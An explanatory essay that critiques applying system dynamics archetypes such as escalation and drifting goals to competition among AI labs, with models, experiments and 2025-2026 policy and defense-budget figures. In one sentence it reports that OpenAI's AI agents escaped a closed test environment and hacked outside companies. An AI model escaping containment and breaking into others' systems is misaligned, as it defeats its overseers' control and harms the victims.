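# Critiques of applying system dynamics archetypes to AI races and lab behavior

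## What are system dynamics archetypes, and how are they applied to AI?

System dynamics is a method for explaining how things change over time. Its practitioners describe a system as accumulated amounts and the rates at which they rise and fall, write equations for how these affect one another, and simulate the system's behavior on a computer. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the field in the late 1950s to study industrial firms. One early puzzle was why a factory's orders and workforce can swing when demand for its products hardly changes. An archetype is a small pattern of feedback that occurs in many systems, paired with a typical story. In "escalation", for example, two rivals keep increasing their effort in response to each other's gains.

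Some writers now use archetypes to explain why the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, usually called labs, race each other and why their safety standards might slip. Part of the appeal is that the explanation doesn't require anyone to behave badly. Each company can act sensibly given its situation, and the industry can still reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen. Judging whether archetypes really explain what labs do requires some understanding of how archetypes work.

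### Stocks, flows and loops

A savings account has all the basic parts of a system dynamics model. The balance is a stock, meaning an accumulated amount (Forrester's word was "level"). Deposits, interest and spending are flows, the rates at which the stock changes. Interest creates a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change. A bigger balance earns more interest, and that interest makes the balance bigger still. At 5 percent, $1,000 earns $50 in the first year and $52.50 in the second. Spending can create a balancing loop, which counteracts a change. If the owner spends more when the balance is high and less when it is low, a rise in the balance leads to more spending, which brings the balance back down.

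A causal loop diagram shows such variables joined by signed arrows, with no equations or quantities. A plus sign means that, other things equal, the second variable moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction. The arrow from balance to spending has a plus, and the arrow from spending back to balance has a minus. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing if it has an even number or none.

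The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger. If an account earns 5 percent a year, the balance grows when the owner spends 3 percent of it a year and shrinks when the owner spends 7 percent, but the diagram is the same in both cases. This is one reason Forrester insisted on simulation.

The archetypes came later than the field, and Peter Senge, also at MIT, brought them to a wide audience of managers in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), described many of the same patterns as "system traps" in *Thinking in Systems*, published posthumously in 2008. The lists differ in length and names. Braun's handbook for managers, *The System Archetypes* (2002), lists ten, which can be used to diagnose a pattern that an organization is already stuck in or to check a plan for a pattern that it might set off. Braun cautions that archetypes are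 "rarely sufficient models in and of themselves", because they are generic and leave out variables that matter in a particular organization.

Escalation and drifting goals are the archetypes most often applied to AI labs, but two others appear occasionally. In "shifting the burden", a quick fix relieves a symptom and so weakens the pressure to find a lasting cure. For example, a lab might patch each misuse of its model without asking why the model is so easy to misuse. In "success to the successful", resources go to whoever is already ahead. The lab with the best model might earn the most money and use it to buy the most computing power for its next model.

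### Escalation, arrow by arrow

Braun illustrates escalation with competing health care organizations that keep putting up new buildings. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, a series of short articles for managers, uses two airlines that keep undercutting each other's fares. Neither example is about AI. The table below applies Braun's diagram to two AI labs, A and B.

| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
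|---|---|---|
| A's research effort → A's capability | + | More staff and computing power produce stronger models |
| A's capability → A's lead over B | + | A's progress widens the lead |
| A's lead over B → threat to A | − | A lab that is well ahead worries less |
| Threat to A → A's research effort | + | A worried lab works harder |
| B's research effort → B's capability | + | As for A |
| B's capability → A's lead over B | − | B's progress narrows A's lead |
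| A's lead over B → threat to B | + | B worries more as A pulls away |
| Threat to B → B's research effort | + | As for A |

The first four arrows form a balancing loop because they include one minus sign. When A slips behind, it works harder, recovers its lead and relaxes. The last four arrows form a second loop, also with one minus sign, and B behaves the same way. From inside either company, the behavior resembles a thermostat's, since the company acts to restore something that has moved away from where it should be.

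Both loops run through the same variable, so A cannot feel safer without making B feel less safe. A's effort raises A's capability, which raises A's lead, which raises the threat to B. B then works harder and becomes more capable, which cuts A's lead, raises the threat to A and increases A's effort again. This longer path through both loops contains two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. It forms a figure-8 in the diagram, and Braun expects both sides' actions to grow exponentially as the cycle repeats.

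Suppose, as an invented example, that both labs score 50 on a capability test and each wants to be 5 points ahead. A rises to 55, B to 60, A to 65, and so on without end, so growth is steady. If each lab instead wants to be 10 percent ahead, the steps get larger every time and growth is exponential, as in Braun's account. If each is content with a tie, B matches A at 55 and both stop. Whether the race escalates, and how fast, therefore depends on what each lab is trying to achieve as well as on their reacting to each other.

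Real escalations eventually stop. In Braun's example, building continues until the cost becomes prohibitive. One competitor may then dominate the market, or one may collapse from overspending. An article in The Systems Thinker gives a more hopeful account, in which one side can end a price war by no longer cutting prices. This removes the other side's reason for cutting, and the escalation can then reverse. The same article gives a military buildup between countries as another example of escalation, though whether "arms race" is the right name for competition in AI is disputed.

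Braun's remedies are to change the measure the parties use to compare themselves, or to find a larger goal they share. Braun admits that this archetype is hard to apply in business, because competitors who agree to stop competing may violate antitrust law.

The loop can also have good effects if the parties compete over something worth having. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the company's strategy in roughly these terms. Anthropic has tried to get labs to compete on safety and so start a "race to the top". In the diagram, safety would replace capability and every arrow would stay the same.

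### Drifting goals and a safety standard

The drifting goals archetype, which Braun calls eroding goals, needs only one organization. It begins with a gap between a standard and actual performance. For example, a lab has promised to run 100 tests for dangerous capabilities before it releases any model, but its staff have finished only 70 by the planned release date.

The lab can close the gap by delaying the release and running the other 30 tests, or by deciding that 70 tests are enough. In the first case, the gap leads to more safety work (plus), the work raises actual performance (plus), and better performance shrinks the gap (minus). In the second, the gap puts pressure on the standard (plus), the pressure lowers the standard (minus), and a lower standard means a smaller gap (plus). Each loop has one minus sign, so both are balancing, and either can close the gap. But lowering the standard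 works at once and has no immediate downside, and afterward nobody has a reason to run the missing tests. The next model starts from a standard of 70. According to Braun, repetition adds a reinforcing effect, because each reduction makes the organization more relaxed about the next.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* also has an installment on this pattern, which explains why managers avoid the first route. Corrective action may fail, takes time to show results, and means admitting that something is wrong, after which people look for someone to blame. Its example is a fictional food company whose potato snacks slowly get worse during a cost-cutting campaign. By the time the company asks its customers what they think, the snacks have fallen short of the quality standard for more than ten years.

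Both accounts add that lowering a goal is sometimes right, which matters a good deal for AI. The original goal may have rested on a bad forecast, or circumstances may have changed unpredictably. The Systems Thinker calls telling legitimate adjustments from real erosion "the key challenge" of the archetype, and the diagram doesn't help, because its arrows are the same in both cases. Braun advises anchoring the goal to something outside the organization, such as competitors' performance. That makes sense for a manufacturer whose competitors make good products, but it is riskier for an AI lab, because a standard tied to rivals' practice will fall if their practice gets worse.

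The pattern can also run upward, when an organization raises its standard each time it meets the old one. The Systems Thinker calls this "soaring" goals.

### Who draws these diagrams for AI

Most applications of system dynamics archetypes to AI are informal, appearing in forum posts and course material, and peer-reviewed examples are hard to find. One of the fullest applications is *Winner Takes All?* (May 2026), a web article that accompanies an online systems thinking textbook. It uses eight loops, drawn as causal loop diagrams, to address whether a single company will come to dominate AI.

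Four of the loops are reinforcing. Better models make a lab's engineers more productive, who then build better models. Models may begin to design and run research experiments themselves. Success attracts money, which buys computing power. Customers' use of a model generates data that competitors cannot get. Four balancing loops counteract these: the limited supply of chips and electricity, the growing difficulty of telling whether a new model is really better, the spread of ideas to rivals, and customers' preference for cheaper models that are good enough. The article rates each loop with words such as "strong", "emerging" or "weakening". It concludes that the industry was close to tipping toward a single winner but had not tipped, and that the outcome would depend on whether automated research became self-sustaining.

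That is a richer picture than any one archetype gives, and the article warns readers against trusting a single loop. The ratings are still the writer's judgment, not calculated from equations. *Winner Takes All?* names neither escalation nor drifting goals, and none of its eight loops concerns a lab's safety standards. Anyone applying those two archetypes to AI labs therefore has to take most of the argument from books about hospitals, airlines and snack foods.

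People in the industry use the language of feedback, but without the diagrams. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which is a reinforcing loop.

### Loosened commitments and calls to slow down

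Any account of how labs behave has to explain conflicting evidence. The main evidence that their standards are slipping comes from two policy documents.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it tests for and guards against severe risks. The new version allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

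Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. The new version dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic reasoned that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. The new version also promised regular public reports on risk.

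Within months, leading figures at the same companies were asking for a slowdown. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

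An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. (Pacing means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up; racing means developing at full speed.) The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, all from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes these tools as ways to verify that companies really are slowing and to hold them all to the same rules at the same time. The signatories said they had not simply slowed down themselves because of "intense competitive pressure", which no lab could ignore alone. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, saying that the world might "at some point in the future" need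 to pace AI's advance, in a statement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The language became more urgent in September, when Amodei's essay called for labs to slow the improvement of their models now. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on September 12 that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is a competitor, wrote "Dario is right". *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

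These were mostly statements, with a few actions. Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators the same access as employees whether or not others did, and Altman promised outside access too. A month earlier OpenAI had said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz also quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read Amodei's essay less favorably, as a case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic.

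On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The next day, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that it has no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

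Speed came up again in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes them as five principles, the fourth of which is a speed limit meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

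## Can a diagram without numbers predict anything, or be proved wrong?

Forrester thought that loop diagrams explain very little until someone simulates them. Richmond (1994), in *System Dynamics/Systems Thinking*, quotes an interview in which Forrester said that systems thinking, by which he meant work that stops short of rigorous modeling, gets people "less than 5 percent of the way" to understanding a system. Forrester set out his reasons in *System Dynamics, Systems Thinking, and Soft OR* (1994). He was writing about methods for studying management problems, but his objections also apply to explanations of AI labs that rely on a diagram nobody has simulated.

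### Stocks, flows and intuition

Forrester complained that causal loop diagrams do not separate stocks from flows. The first arrow in the escalation diagram for AI labs has this problem. It runs from a lab's research effort to its capability and is marked with a plus sign, which implies that a cut in effort lowers capability. But capability is a stock that research adds to, so a lab that halves its research keeps its existing models and goes on improving them more slowly.

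The difference matters for any proposal to slow AI down. Suppose a lab's new models bring 10 safety problems a month and its staff fix 6. If the lab slows down so that only 8 new problems appear each month, the backlog still grows by 2 a month. It shrinks only when fewer than 6 appear.

Forrester also held that people cannot reliably predict by intuition how a complex feedback system will behave. Experiments suggest that people struggle even with systems that have no feedback. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph whose two lines showed how many people entered and left a department store each minute over half an hour. All of them had taken calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

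Nearly all participants could read the graph of people entering and leaving the store. 96 percent correctly found the minute when the most people entered, and 95 percent found the minute when the most people left. But only 44 percent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute takes no calculation. The store fills while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross, at minute 13. Instead, 29 percent chose minute 8, when the line for people entering was furthest above the line for people leaving. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

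The students had about ten minutes, no grade depended on the answers, and the course had just begun. The result still seems robust. The difficulty persisted in further experiments where Cronin and colleagues simplified the graph, changed the setting and offered incentives. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* (2015) replicated the result with 400 participants.

Feedback and delays make a system's behavior harder to predict. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) had people manage inventories in a simulated beer distribution chain, where goods arrived some time after they were ordered. Players kept ordering without allowing for what was already on its way. Their inventories swung widely, and most players blamed outside events for swings that their own decisions had caused.

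Two findings support the other side. Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice, although people can't practice an AI race. Richmond reports that people can reliably work through many simple systems in their heads, but he means with drawings that show stocks and flows, which causal loop diagrams leave out.

This would matter little if earlier simulations had validated the archetypes. Forrester said that Senge drew the ones in *The Fifth Discipline* from models that people had already simulated. But *Mad, Bad and Dangerous To Know?* (Lane and Smart, 1994) traces the form of half of them to loop diagrams that Meadows published in 1982. Some of those diagrams restated lessons that Forrester had drawn from complex simulations, including one of a city, and others presented lessons of Meadows's own. So some of the archetypes derive from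 simulations, but indirectly.

Whichever history is right, the support doesn't transfer to AI. A simulation of a city or factory depends on numbers specific to it, and someone who applies the diagram to AI labs does so without those numbers. A modeler could supply new ones. Corben (1995), in *Improving the Accessibility of Modelling for Management Learning*, turned several of the archetypes back into simulation models.

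### One diagram, two outcomes

A small model of escalation shows how much depends on the numbers. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for arms races between countries, and a version of them can describe two AI labs. Let x be lab A's research effort and y be lab B's:

dx/dt = k(c·y − x) + g

dy/dt = k(c·x − y) + g

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a lab's effort changes. Each lab moves toward c times its rival's level, and k sets how quickly it moves. If c is 1.1, a lab aims for 10 percent more effort than its rival, and if c is 0.5, it aims for half as much. The last term, g, is a constant push independent of the rival, such as customer demand.

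If k and g are both 1 and both labs start at zero, their efforts stay equal and both equations reduce to dx/dt = (c − 1)x + 1. When c is 0.5, growth stops once 0.5x equals 1, so effort settles at 2. When c is 1.1, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, which is always positive, so effort grows without limit.

| Time | Each lab's effort, c = 0.5 | Each lab's effort, c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
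| 1 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 6.49 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 63.9 |

As with the savings account, the signed diagram is the same in both cases, because changing c from 0.5 to 1.1 doesn't change the arrows or their signs. More effort by either lab still pushes the other's effort up (plus), and each lab's own effort still holds back its further growth (minus). The diagram alone therefore can't show whether the race will level off or keep growing. Early observations wouldn't help much either, since effort rises quickly at first in both columns.

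The two labs can have different values of c. Suppose A wants to be 50 percent ahead of B, while B is content with half of A's effort. The race settles, with A at 10 and B at 6. If B instead aims for 70 percent of A's effort, the race never settles, even though B still wants to stay behind. The race settles only if the two labs' values of c multiply to less than 1, and few people would guess that from a drawing of two loops.

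The diagram identifies a way a race could run out of control, through the labs' reactions to each other. If neither lab reacts, c is zero, the reinforcing loop disappears, and each lab's effort settles at 1. *Qualitative Systems Dynamics* (Smith, 2000) shows that in limited situations, diagrams with some added information can support reliable predictions about whether a system is stable, but the plain escalation diagram lacks this information.

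Inferring the diagram from behavior is no more reliable. If c is zero, so that the labs ignore each other, but the outside push g grows exponentially because chips keep getting cheaper, both labs' effort also grows exponentially. From outside this looks like escalation, though neither lab is reacting to the other. Lane and Smart criticize users of archetypes for inferring structure from a pattern of behavior in this way, an inference that other system dynamics modelers treat as only suggestive.

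A better test would use a case in which one lab changes pace for its own reasons. OpenAI's pause in model training after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 might be one. If c is well above zero, rivals should have slowed down a little, or at least sped up less than they would have without the pause. To check this, researchers would need monthly figures for the rivals' research effort and a way to account for other events that summer.

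### Could the labs' record count against drifting goals?

The drifting goals archetype is also hard to prove wrong because it fits a rising, or "soaring", standard as well as a falling one. If a lab's standard doesn't change at all, one can say that corrective action closed the gap first.

All of these explanations could apply to the labs' record in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their written commitments, which looks like drifting goals. Within months their leaders were calling for a slowdown and promising access to outside evaluators, which could be read as soaring goals. Because the archetype fits both changes, neither is evidence for it.

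In the drifting goals archetype, an organization lowers a standard because its own performance has fallen short. Both companies explained their changes by citing what less careful rivals might do, and neither cited a shortfall of its own. If that was the real reason, the pressure came from competition, and drifting goals on its own is the wrong explanation.

A defender of the archetype could still explain away a company's good reasons for lowering its standard. The Systems Thinker warns that "daily survival pressures" can lead people to rationalize that a goal needed correcting, so those reasons may themselves be a symptom of drift. That may well be true of some companies. But if good and bad reasons both count as drift, nothing a lab could say would be evidence against the archetype. Lane and Smart make a similar complaint about archetypes in general, arguing that people who learn to see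 the world through them have no way to question whether the archetypes are appropriate.

In 1980, ten years before *The Fifth Discipline*, Senge and J. A. Bell wrote a paper on refutability, meaning how readily evidence could show a model to be wrong. According to Lane and Smart, Bell and Senge saw an advantage in models that cover a whole class of systems, because each new model of a particular case tests the general model's assumptions and gives it another chance to fail. Forrester and Senge described such a test the same year. The modeler keeps the general structure, takes the numbers from the particular case, and checks whether the model still passes. Lane and Smart, writing in 1994, knew of no published example.

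Researchers could apply that procedure to an escalation model of AI labs by estimating k, c and g from the labs' behavior and checking whether the equations reproduced what happened next. They can't apply it to the causal loop diagram, because it has no numbers to replace.

Drifting goals can be tested more simply, without a full model. A researcher could list every test and safeguard that the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, as they stand on December 31, 2026, require before a release. For each major release in 2027, the researcher would record which requirements the lab met and which it missed, then check whether the lab weakened or dropped any of them in the following 12 months. Drifting goals implies that labs will weaken the requirements they missed more often than the ones they met, because falling short of a standard puts pressure on it. If by December 31, 2028, the labs have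 weakened missed requirements no more often than met ones, drifting goals has failed as an explanation of these labs in this period.

In an invented example, labs miss 10 requirements and later weaken 6 of them, and meet 40 and later weaken 4. The rates are 60 percent and 10 percent, as the archetype predicts. If they instead weaken 2 of the 10 and 8 of the 40, both rates are 20 percent, and missing the requirements doesn't explain why they were weakened. It would also help to record the dates of rivals' releases, since a cluster of weakened requirements after those dates would point to competition.

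The test covers only two companies, so one policy revision could swing the result. If the labs miss no requirements, it provides no evidence. It also depends on the labs disclosing what they missed, and a lab under pressure might prefer to describe a missed requirement as one that never applied. Still, the result could count against the archetype, which can't be proved wrong in the form people usually give it.

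### Are bad numbers better than none?

One reply to these criticisms is that archetypes shouldn't be used for prediction at all. The Systems Thinker's *Modeling for Learning Organizations*, a review of a book that Sterman co-edited, reports his view that loop diagrams and archetypes are working hypotheses, too imprecise to predict the outcomes of decisions. The review adds that teams often want to act on a new diagram right away, and that this can be the worst thing to do. This reply is a reasonable defense of archetypes as teaching aids, but it doesn't support using the escalation archetype to forecast that AI labs will keep speeding up.

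Geoff Coyle, who had built quantified models for decades, gave a more combative reply. In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999), he argued that a simulation with poorly founded numbers can produce "plausible nonsense". His main example was a 1977 model of the collapse of Maya civilization in the 9th century. In the theory behind it, rulers whose prestige was under threat made commoners build monuments. This took the commoners away from farming, which cut the food supply and led to still more monuments. Coyle thought the loop diagram was useful because it showed that the theory could explain a collapse.

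The simulation needed numbers that nobody had. The modelers assumed that a monument lasted 1,000 years and that the elite judged monument building over a 75-year period, a figure for which Coyle found "not a shred of evidence". In the simulation, about 3 million Maya died within ten years and the population fell effectively to zero, but millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

Coyle also showed that combining influences the wrong way can produce large errors. If a modeler assumes that three influences each cut a quantity in half, and multiplies them, the result is 0.125. If only the worst influence matters, the answer should be 0.5, four times as much. A model of a lab's safety standards could easily contain the same error, because it would have to combine commercial pressure, rivals' progress and the workload of the safety staff. It would also need a scale for things like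 the "threat" in the escalation diagram, and it is unclear what a threat level of 0.5 would mean. Coyle raised the same problem with a score of 0.5 for a company's ability to carry out its emergency plans, which could mean that it can carry out half the plans or half of every plan.

Coyle made the case again in a 2000 article. Jack Homer and Rogelio Oliva responded in *Maps and models in system dynamics* (2001), arguing that simulation nearly always adds value. Coyle replied in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva* (2001) that they agreed on much and differed mainly over how much quantification adds to a diagram.

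The two-lab model gives some support to each side. With k and g still at 1, equal labs settle at 10 if c is 0.9 and never settle if it is 1.1. If nobody can measure c more closely than that, the simulation can't forecast the race, and a curve drawn from it and presented with confidence would deserve Coyle's description. But writing down the equations shows that the outcome depends on whether c is above or below 1. Researchers then know what to measure, and the finding holds even if they never manage to measure it. In this example, Homer and Oliva have the stronger argument, provided that the modeler reports the whole range of results.

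In the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, Homer later proposed a compromise in which diagrams and simulations would both be graded the way biomedical researchers grade their work. An A requires a formally testable model, with strong evidence that its causal links are real and that its behavior matches history. Work with strong evidence of only one kind gets at most a B, and work with neither gets a C. A diagram can't be formally tested, so it can earn at most a B. Homer also conceded that a simulation without enough evidence may be no more reliable than a good diagram.

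By that standard, an escalation diagram borrowed from a book about hospitals starts at C when applied to AI labs, but it could move toward a B. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" blamed competition, which is insider testimony that rivals' progress affects a lab's own effort. Their testimony doesn't show how strong that effect is.

The use of archetypes without numbers still has serious defenders. In *Polycrisis patterns*, Collste, Apetrei and colleagues (2025) apply three archetypes to crises that make one another worse, such as climate change and inequality. They don't discuss AI labs. They argue that archetypes give people from different fields a common language, and that mapping the loops can suggest where to intervene. They also propose using archetypes to describe the results of large simulations in terms more people can follow. Forrester would have had little reason to object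 to that use, since the simulation comes first.

Collste and colleagues call their diagrams illustrative and say that both the strength and the direction of the links may vary between domains. In an example about combustion engines, they acknowledge that adding more intermediate variables could change some of the signs. This matters because changing one sign turns a reinforcing loop into a balancing one. For AI labs, the most doubtful sign may be the one on the link between a rival's lead and a lab's effort. A lab may work harder if it falls slightly behind but give up if it falls hopelessly behind, and the escalation diagram can show only one of these responses.

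## Is the competition in AI an arms race?

Military buildups are a standard example of the escalation archetype, and politicians often describe AI as an arms race between the United States and China. Several scholars think this description is wrong. Most of them write about states, so their arguments apply to AI labs only by extension. If they are right, the arms race comparison no longer supports applying the archetype to AI, but rivals may still react to each other as it describes.

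### A civilian technology

Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019 that technological competition across whole economies, as well as in warfare, "is not really an arms race". *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, Mecklin's editor's introduction to the same issue, adds that AI is many technologies and that most of their uses are probably not military.

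Roff also thought the label could do harm, because governments that see the competition in military terms may adopt policies that escalate their rivalry and make actual conflict more likely. For example, a government that regards a rival's progress in logistics software as a weapons program has a reason to build weapons in response.

But a mostly civilian technology can provoke a military reaction. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers mainly about states, includes one by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why AI is hard to control by treaty. They argue that its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A government that can't tell what a rival's data center is for may assume it is military. This weakens the argument that AI is too civilian for an arms race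 and strengthens Roff's warning about the label.

### Wallace's test

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, put numbers to the objection. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have uses in nearly every industry. Since armies can build such technologies into weapons, Scharre also checks military AI against a definition of an arms race that Michael Wallace published in 1979. It has four conditions:

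- Military spending grows abnormally fast in two or more countries at once.
- The growth comes from their military rivalry and not from unrelated domestic causes.
- Their foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25.

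Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, but finds that military AI does not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government identified about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defense budget for fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Private companies were investing far more, but mostly not in weapons, so Scharre thought that counting their money would make "arms race" an even worse description.

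The 0.7 percent is AI research's share of the budget, so it can't be compared directly with Wallace's threshold, which is a growth rate. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research spending from $5 billion to $10 billion, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. Raising the budget's growth from 5 percent to 10 percent would have required AI research spending to grow eightfold in a single year. AI spending was therefore too small to drive an arms race in 2020, even if it was growing quickly. Scharre notes that other scholars use different thresholds and some use none, though most look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

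### The test with 2026 figures

The American numbers have since grown much larger. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, a 42 percent increase according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a quarter as much.

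The $53.6 billion covers more than Scharre's $5 billion, so comparing them doesn't show that military AI spending has grown tenfold. Scharre's figure is an outside estimate of spending on AI research, while the newer one also includes the drones themselves and moving supplies under threat of attack. Accounting labels don't separate research from equipment, because the Pentagon can buy equipment with research money, as one of its officials told reporters.

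The Pentagon also planned to spread the $53.6 billion over five years, according to an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. That averages about $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon sought for 2026 alone.

Congress has not approved the money either. The $53.6 billion is part of the $350 billion in the request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) reported in late August that the House had passed a budget plan with $60 billion for defense instead of the $350 billion, and that the Senate had postponed a vote on its own $60 billion plan. Separately, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its regular spending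 bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them.

Congress passed a stopgap funding bill. It keeps current weapons programs at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11 and bars new ones, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes funding stopgap, averting government shutdown in October* (2026). *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that the full-year defense budget was still unsettled.

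Whether US spending passes Wallace's threshold depends largely on the reconciliation bill. A request that is 42 percent above the current budget implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, which gives these rough growth rates:

| If Congress approves | Total | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The full request | $1.5 trillion | 42 percent |
| The regular request and $60 billion through reconciliation | $1.21 trillion | About 15 percent |
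| The regular request only | $1.15 trillion | About 9 percent |

An arms race needs at least two countries, so even the full request could not meet the test alone. China's official defense budget for 2026 is about 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), up 7 percent. China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026) calls this the 11th consecutive year of single-digit growth and the smallest rise since 2021. Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) reports a modest slowdown, from 7.2 percent in each of the previous three years. China's growth is above Wallace's normal range but well short of 10 percent, at least on official figures.

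The American increase also has several causes. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee cites China, but also Russia, Iran, North Korea and a shortage of munitions that the year's military operations exposed. At the Pentagon's budget briefing, an official justified the drone money by pointing to Ukraine. Rivalry with China is part of the explanation, but applying Wallace's test would require knowing how much of the growth that rivalry caused.

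So the competition still fails the test, though less clearly than in 2021. If Congress passed the full request and China's growth doubled, the competition would meet the spending condition, and the remaining dispute would be about causes. Most of the American increase would still not be for AI. The drone request rose $40.2 billion from the previous year, about 9 percent of the total increase.

### Adoption and the military value of speed

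Scharre repeated the objection in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez released in December 2025, four months before the Pentagon's request. Citing an estimate that AI receives about 1 percent of the defense budget, he said: "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." Judging by spending, the real priority was the F-35 fighter. The Senate committee's bill supports this view. It gives the F-35 $14 billion, more than twice what it gives drones and defenses against them.

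Scharre prefers to call the contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use AI well. If the US military is 5 to 10 years behind American labs, as Scharre estimates, a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese labs would make no practical difference on the battlefield.

A company that justifies its speed by national defense has a weak case if the army won't use its newest model for years. The estimate of that delay could become outdated if the Pentagon gets its drone money and spends it well. The delay also doesn't affect the commercial reasons for speed, since customers can adopt a new model the day it comes out.

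### No finish line, and perhaps no prize

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and reject the idea of a race. The two law professors write mainly about the United States and China but also discuss labs directly. They argue that a race needs a finish line, such as the Moon in the space race, and that AI competition has none. In their view, a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by permanently disabling its rival, which would mean conquest or something close to it.

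That is a good objection to treating AI as a sprint, but it leaves escalation alone, since the archetype has no finish line either.

Arbel and Tokson's argument about leaking knowledge is more relevant to the diagram. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing experience, which are harder to copy.

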